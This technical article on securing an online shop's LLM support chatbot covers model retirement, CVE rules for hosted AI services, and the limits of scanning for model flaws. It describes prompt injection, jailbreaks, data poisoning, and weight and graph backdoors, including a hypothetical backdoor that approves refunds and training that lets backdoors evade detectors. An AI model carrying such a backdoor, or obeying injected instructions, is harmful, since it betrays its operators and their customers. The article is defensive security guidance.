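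Pinning a model version does not freeze the software around the model. Anthropic can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each piece of text from the model's predictions. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A team can look for such differences by regularly sending the same test questions, but it can't tell from the answers alone which part changed.

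### What happens when a model is retired

Providers differ in how much warning they give and what happens to later requests:

| Provider | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with a 404 error |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised ones, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
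| Google's Gemini API | Varies by model | Fail, or go to a newer model |

These terms come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's deprecation policy and Google's API changelog. OpenAI's minimum notice periods do not apply when safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its current policy for generally available models is at least six months.

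Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later it deprecated the model and began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Applications kept working, but customers were getting answers from a model the developers might never have tested. Returning an error would have been more disruptive but much easier to notice. If a chatbot can approve refunds, an error is probably safer than an untested replacement.

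A retired fallback is easy to overlook because the application seldom calls it. Suppose the chatbot's hosted fallback is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired from its own API on 30 November 2026. The chatbot would work until vLLM failed, and then the fallback would fail too. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments of a retiring model, but a fallback that the shop hasn't called for months might not count as active. If the shop buys the model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon sets the retirement date.

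Changing the model name may not be enough to fix the fallback. Anthropic's newer models reject requests with a non-default `temperature`, the setting that controls how varied the answers are. If the chatbot's old configuration sets it, the replacement model could return an error.

A team can check model retirement dates automatically. OpenAI's list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field, so a daily job could look up each model in litellm's configuration and warn the team 60 days before its shutdown date. The job should also warn when a configured model is missing from the list. A missing date does not guarantee that the model will stay available.

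### How providers disclose flaws

Flaws in hosted services can receive CVEs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) bar an issuer from refusing a CVE solely because a product is in the cloud or uses AI. The rules recommend publishing a flaw and assigning a CVE if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the provider need to act or assess their risk.

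This is only a recommendation, so a provider can fix a flaw without publishing anything. If someone else makes the flaw public, the provider normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If it declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw qualifies and, if so, have another issuer assign the identifier.

When a flaw affects only hosted services, its CVE record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Google Cloud gives CVEs to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

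Once the provider has fixed its servers, customers have nothing to patch because they have no copy of the affected software. Blocking releases over the CVE would not make their chatbots safer. But attackers may have used the flaw before the fix, so customers should ask how long the service was exposed and whether anyone accessed its data, then replace any keys that could have leaked.

Whether customers need to act can depend on who runs the software. LiteLLM patched its cloud service against the management-page flaw before publishing the notice, but teams that run litellm themselves, like the shop's, had to upgrade. In March, Mistral (2026) published affected versions and a fix for a file-access flaw in AI Studio, which some customers run on their own machines. The CVE rules don't allow the hosted-only tag when a flaw affects both hosted software and software that customers run themselves.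 A customer of the hosted version may therefore see a record that seems to call for an upgrade and have to ask the provider whether it has already fixed the flaw.

Other flaws appear in private catalogues. *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes how instructions hidden in an email could make Mistral's assistant send conversation data to an attacker. 0DIN lists the flaw under its own case number and gives full details only to customers of its threat feed.

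A provider's advisory page can be short for reasons unrelated to the service's security. Mistral's *Security advisories* covers flaws and incidents that can require customers to review something or act, and lists two for 2026. Flaws that Mistral fixed without customers having to do anything may not appear there.

### Substitutes for scanning

Since the shop can't scan the service, it needs other evidence about the provider and ways to limit the damage if something goes wrong:

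| Substitute | Evidence it gives | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Provider advisories | Flaws and incidents that the provider chose to publish | Flaws it fixed quietly or has not found |
| Audit reports | An independent opinion on certain controls, usually over a past period | The service's current vulnerabilities |
| Contract terms | What the provider must do, and the customer's remedy if it doesn't | Whether the provider is doing it |
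| Service inventory | Which applications use the service and what data they send | Any use that nobody recorded |
| Restricted keys | Limits that the shop can test | Misuse within those limits |
| Tested fallback | Proof that the alternative worked on the day of the test | Whether it will work under a heavier load |

The shop should check an audit report's dates, any problems the auditor found, and whether the report covers the API the shop uses. A good report on the provider's office systems would be little help in judging its inference servers.

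The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that contracts set out security requirements and who is responsible for what, and that customers make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The shop could ask for a reporting deadline in hours, a minimum notice period before the provider retires a model, and a promise not to redirect requests to another model. It could also ask how quickly the provider patches its inference software. A small shop probably can't negotiate these terms with a large provider, but it can compare providers' standard terms and remove customers' names and addresses from questions before sending them.

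CycloneDX can list services as well as packages, so the hosted model can go in the same inventory as litellm. An entry might look like this, with invented names and dates:

```json
{
  "services": [
    {
      "provider": { "name": "Example AI" },
      "name": "Chat API",
      "authenticated": true,
      "data": [
        {
          "flow": "bi-directional",
          "classification": "customer messages"
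        }
      ],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "shop:model", "value": "example-chat-4-20260801" },
        { "name": "shop:retirement", "value": "2027-02-01" },
        { "name": "shop:key-owner", "value": "chatbot team" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

When the provider reports an incident, the team can immediately see from the inventory which data may have been exposed and who can replace the key. The provider's usage records can help keep the inventory accurate. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export usage by API key and model, which could reveal an application missing from the inventory.

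The chatbot should have its own key, with a spending limit and permission only to call the model, if the provider offers such restrictions. The team can test the key by trying to list the account's stored files, which should fail. A key without file access would have stopped an attacker from reading those files through the Pydantic AI flaw. An application that needs stored files can't use a key this strict, but it can have a separate account that holds only its own files. A thief can still run up costs on a well-restricted key until the team cancels it.

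To test the fallback, the team can cut off vLLM in a test copy of the chatbot and send a fixed set of customer questions to the hosted model. It should compare the answers, response times and costs with the previous test. Then it should also cancel the test key and check that the chatbot passes customers to a person when neither model is available. If the provider later reports a break-in, the team can disconnect the hosted model immediately, knowing that the chatbot can work without it.

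## Flaws in a model's behaviour that scanning cannot match

The chatbot's model could pass every check in the admission rule and still misbehave. Converting it to safetensors leaves intact any backdoor in the weights, such as one that approves refunds when a message contains an odd phrase.

### What a matchable record needs

The record for CVE-2026-42208 names a component, a limited range of affected versions and a fixed version, so a scanner can test for the flaw by comparing version numbers. The CVE Program recommends assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists, but it requires every record to name at least one affected product.

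Most flaws in a model's behaviour lack at least one of these elements:

| Flaw | Named component | Limited set of versions | Test for presence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Only if an application is at fault | Rarely, since most models are susceptible | Results vary between runs | Usually partial |
| Jailbreak | Often several models at once | Unclear, especially for hosted models | Results vary between runs | Retraining or filters, usually partial |
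| Poisoned training data | The dataset | Yes for the dataset, rarely for models trained on it | A hash finds the dataset, not its effects | Retrain without the data |
| Learned backdoor | The weight file | Yes, but altered copies escape | A hash, once someone has found the backdoor | Replace the model |

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read, such as a customer's email. Models are prone to this because instructions and data reach them as one stream of text. A vulnerability record that listed "language models" as affected would match every LLM application, and no upgrade would clear the match.

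A scanner can match a prompt-injection record when the fault is in a particular application. The vulnerability database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, has such a record for GitLab, a platform for hosting code. The record lists three exact version ranges, the first from 16.0 to before 17.6.5, and puts the flaw under CWE-1427, a weakness class specifically for applications that fail to neutralise input before putting it in a prompt. A scanner can match this record as easily as the one for litellm.

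A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break rules its developer trained it to follow. The same prompt may work on models from several companies, then fail when retried on one of them. A provider can also add a filter without changing the model's name, so a list of affected versions could suddenly become wrong.

Poisoned data is easier to specify, because a dataset can have a version and a hash. But the models trained on it are hard to find, because few developers publish which datasets they used. Even a model trained on the poisoned examples may not have learned the behaviour the attacker wanted.

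A learned backdoor comes closest to meeting the requirements. If researchers found one in the chatbot's model, they could publish a record like this (the details are invented):

```
component:  pkg:huggingface/example-user/shop-support-7b
affected:   pytorch_model.bin with SHA-256 5e0d7c1a93b6...
test:       compare the file's hash
fix:        none; stop using the model
```

The shop could match this against its AI-BOM. It would find the converted model too, but only because the team kept the original file's hash. Fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the file's hash but may leave the backdoor in place. The ancestors listed in an AI-BOM would help to find such copies. All of this depends on somebody finding the backdoor first.

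### Backdoors in the graph and in the weights

A model's computation graph is the operations it performs on its input and their order. Some file formats store this graph together with the weights. An attacker can add operations that detect a pattern in the input and change the answer when it appears. This requires no training, but the extra operations remain visible in the file. A scanner may find them by comparing the graph with the model's published design. It could still miss some, because each added operation may be ordinary arithmetic.

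A learned backdoor changes only the values of a model's weights. The model's operations and the names and shapes of its weight tensors stay the same. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these values, so a difference from the base model is not evidence of tampering.

Safetensors files don't contain a graph, so vLLM builds the chatbot's graph from its own code. A graph backdoor would therefore have to come from a tampered copy of vLLM or from code shipped with the model, which the admission rule refuses. Using safetensors and refusing shipped code don't stop a backdoor in the weights.

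### How well detectors find learned backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced the best-tested scanner so far for models with public weights. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour the trigger causes. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai explain in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) that the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised. The scanner then looks for phrases that unusually affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input counts.

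According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed output. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, so their output varied. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them.

Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of any hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts on which they differ most. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also stand out, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the exact phrase.

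Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines a suspect model's weights without running it. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word). It then compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the backdoor trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

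| Detector | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with fixed outputs | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Several families, many with about 7 billion parameters | Ranks prompts, with no yes-or-no answer | No rate |
| Khilar | Two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |

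Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the top ten groups of prompts pointed to the backdoor in the eight backdoored models in their main comparison. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose prompts were all far from the trigger might see nothing unusual.

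The false-alarm figures come from very few clean models. Finding no false alarms in 13 is consistent with a true rate of about 20%. How far a clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor depends mainly on the detection rate. Microsoft's scanner missed about one in eight backdoors, so a clean result cuts the odds to roughly an eighth of their previous level, provided the backdoor resembles those in the test. The refund backdoor may not resemble them, because the chatbot could approve a refund in many different words.

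Detection also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues varied the planting method in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* because detectors that score well on standard benchmarks may not find backdoors reliably elsewhere. One of the attacks Khilar built against the new method trained eight models to score low on its measure. All eight escaped detection, and their backdoors still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a comparable attack on their own detector and could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, but they tested only one natural strategy, so a better one may exist.

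Size is another obstacle for methods that read only the weights. Khilar cites one that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 (0.5 is chance) at 7 billion, about the size of the chatbot's model. The shop also doesn't know which revision of the base model the stranger started from, so it can't be sure it is subtracting the right weights. Microsoft's scanner is more practical because the chatbot's model is within the range of sizes the scanner has been tested on.

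No detector will find every backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Khilar points out that an attacker who has to plant the backdoor through training examples is more constrained, and may leave traces that a detector can find. The stranger who fine-tuned the chatbot's model probably used training examples, but the shop can't confirm it.

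A backdoor may be easier to notice as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger, but the models they monitored were built by researchers for the purpose. A monitor like this needs access to the model's internals, so the shop could try one on vLLM but not on the hosted model.

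### What advisories leave out about the model

Some published advisories involve a model's behaviour, but their structured fields don't show it. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for keywords such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories for 133 packages. The researchers then read each package's documentation and judged that 35 of the advisories were for packages unrelated to LLMs.

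The advisories covered 99 weakness classes. The most common were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22). These classes describe the mistake in the code, but not whether an attacker reaches that code through a prompt, a model's answer or an ordinary web request.

To recover that information, two researchers read 100 of the advisories and sorted them by OWASP's ten categories of LLM risk. An advisory could belong to several:

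| OWASP category | Advisories | Most common weakness class |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 20 | Command injection |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Allocating resources without limits |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 | None stood out |
| Improper handling of model output | 12 | Command injection |
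| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialization |
| Weaknesses in document search data | 1 | None stood out |

In one advisory, an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments that a model passed to a tool, and the tool ran them as a command. The flaw is correctly classed as "command injection", and a scanner can match the package to the advisory. But a team that reads only the class might check its web forms and overlook the documents its model reads.

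The study can't show how common model-level flaws are, because GitHub's database covers flaws in packages. A jailbreak that works on a dozen models has no obvious place in it. Even the database's "poisoning" advisories mainly concerned document-retrieval components, and their most common weakness was unsafe deserialization, a coding error.

### Should flaws in models get CVEs?

The CVE Program's rules let issuers assign a CVE identifier to a backdoored model but don't require it. Issuers may treat a product modified to become malicious, such as one with a backdoor, as a vulnerability. Issuers should generally not treat a method of getting past a detector as a vulnerability, which would exclude many ways of evading a model's safety filters. If an issuer can't decide after a reasonable effort, the rules recommend assigning an identifier.

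The programme has found it hard to be more specific. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January report that its AI working group surveyed members about which cases deserved a CVE and got "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook on issues such as prompt injection and unsafe model loading. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

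Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, describes the group's proposal for prompt injections. Those that cause a familiar kind of harm, such as exposing personal data, could qualify, but those that merely get past a filter generally would not. According to the CVE Program (2025), the group also discussed tags to mark AI-related records. These tags would supply some of the information missing from the GitHub advisories.

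NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the best case for not assigning CVEs to most model flaws. It compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack. The database runs the query as designed, and the fault lies in the application that let an attacker write it. NVIDIA asks whether a CVE would help users find and fix a problem in a particular model, or would only repeat that all models are open to a certain kind of attack. A blocking policy would have to either ignore the second kind of record or stop every release.

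OpenAI (2025) similarly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies from the CVE policy for its own products, and directs people to report them through other channels.

The best counterargument is that a shared name is useful even without a patch. Keller describes findings scattered across blogs and code repositories under different labels, which makes it hard for security teams to tell whether two reports describe the same problem. Leaving these flaws to application developers also assumes that they will hear about them, and the dispute over Ray showed how badly that assumption can fail.

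The two sides agree more than they seem to. NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately backdoored weights, because a poisoned file is a specific thing that people can track. A record would also help the shop most in that case. The two sides mainly disagree about behaviour that many models share, and a separate reporting system suits that better.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and found that someone who discovers a flaw affecting several companies usually has to report it to each one. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and most record only the model's name in a structured way. Developers said they also need to know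 the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, for example through a website or an API.

FLARE-AI collects these details once and can send the same machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement, in which organisations subscribe to tags such as "Llama 3.3" and receive the relevant reports. A shop could subscribe to the tags for the models in its AI-BOM. It should test its own application when a report arrives, because a matching model name doesn't show that the flaw affects the application.

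Adding thousands of model flaws to the CVE list would also be badly timed. The CVE Program (2026) reports that participants at a July 2026 forum on vulnerabilities found with AI described a sharp rise in their workload and reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

### What a passed test means

Behavioural testing means sending a model prompts and checking what it does. The chatbot's team could test for the failures that would hurt the shop most, such as refunding an order that doesn't exist, revealing another customer's address or obeying an instruction hidden in a help article. The tests should use the same settings and chat template as the live server, and the team should run each one many times because answers vary. If 300 attempts produce no failure, the team can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for that kind of attempt is below 1%.

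That confidence does not extend to other kinds of prompts, and a backdoor trigger is designed to be one that nobody would try. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 3,800 years.

Guided searches for backdoor triggers find more than guessing does, but still too few. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by sending each answer back as the next prompt, in the hope that the model would drift towards its own trigger. This found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt, and raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. Neither method found anything in one of the six backdoored models, so a team relying on them would have passed that model.

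A clean scan shows only that no vulnerability record matched the model. Most models on Hugging Face scan clean by default because nobody writes records for them. A passed test is direct evidence about the model itself, but only for the prompts that the team tried, and the result may no longer hold if the team changes the model, the prompt or a setting.

The team can still run tests whenever one of those things changes and block the release if the failure rate exceeds an agreed limit. It should keep some of the tests private so that nobody can tune a model to pass them.

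### Limiting what the model can do

Testing can't rule out a backdoor, so the shop should also limit the damage a misbehaving model can cause. Keller recommends tighter authorisation for tools, checks on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse, because some of these flaws will never get a patch. For refunds, the limits could be:

1. The shop's code supplies the customer's identity from the login. The model cannot choose whose orders to look up.
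2. The model can only request a refund. Ordinary code checks that the customer paid for the order and has not already had the money back.
3. A person approves any refund above $20, and any second refund to the same customer within a month.
4. The model has no tools for running commands, reading files or sending email.
5. The team gets an alert when refunds rise sharply, and can switch them off without stopping the chatbot.

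These limits work the same way whether the model misbehaves because of a prompt injection, a jailbreak or a backdoor. They are also easier to check than the model. A developer can read the code that enforces the $20 limit and test it at $19.99 and $20.01, and each amount will give the same result every time.

Some harm is still possible within the limits. An attacker with the trigger phrase and 100 customer accounts that have each paid for an order could take up to $2,000 in a month. The model could also give a customer wrong or offensive advice, which no permission check would stop. The shop can lower the refund limit to risk less money, but this makes more work for its staff. The shop's own code enforces the limits, so they still apply when vLLM fails and the hosted model answers.
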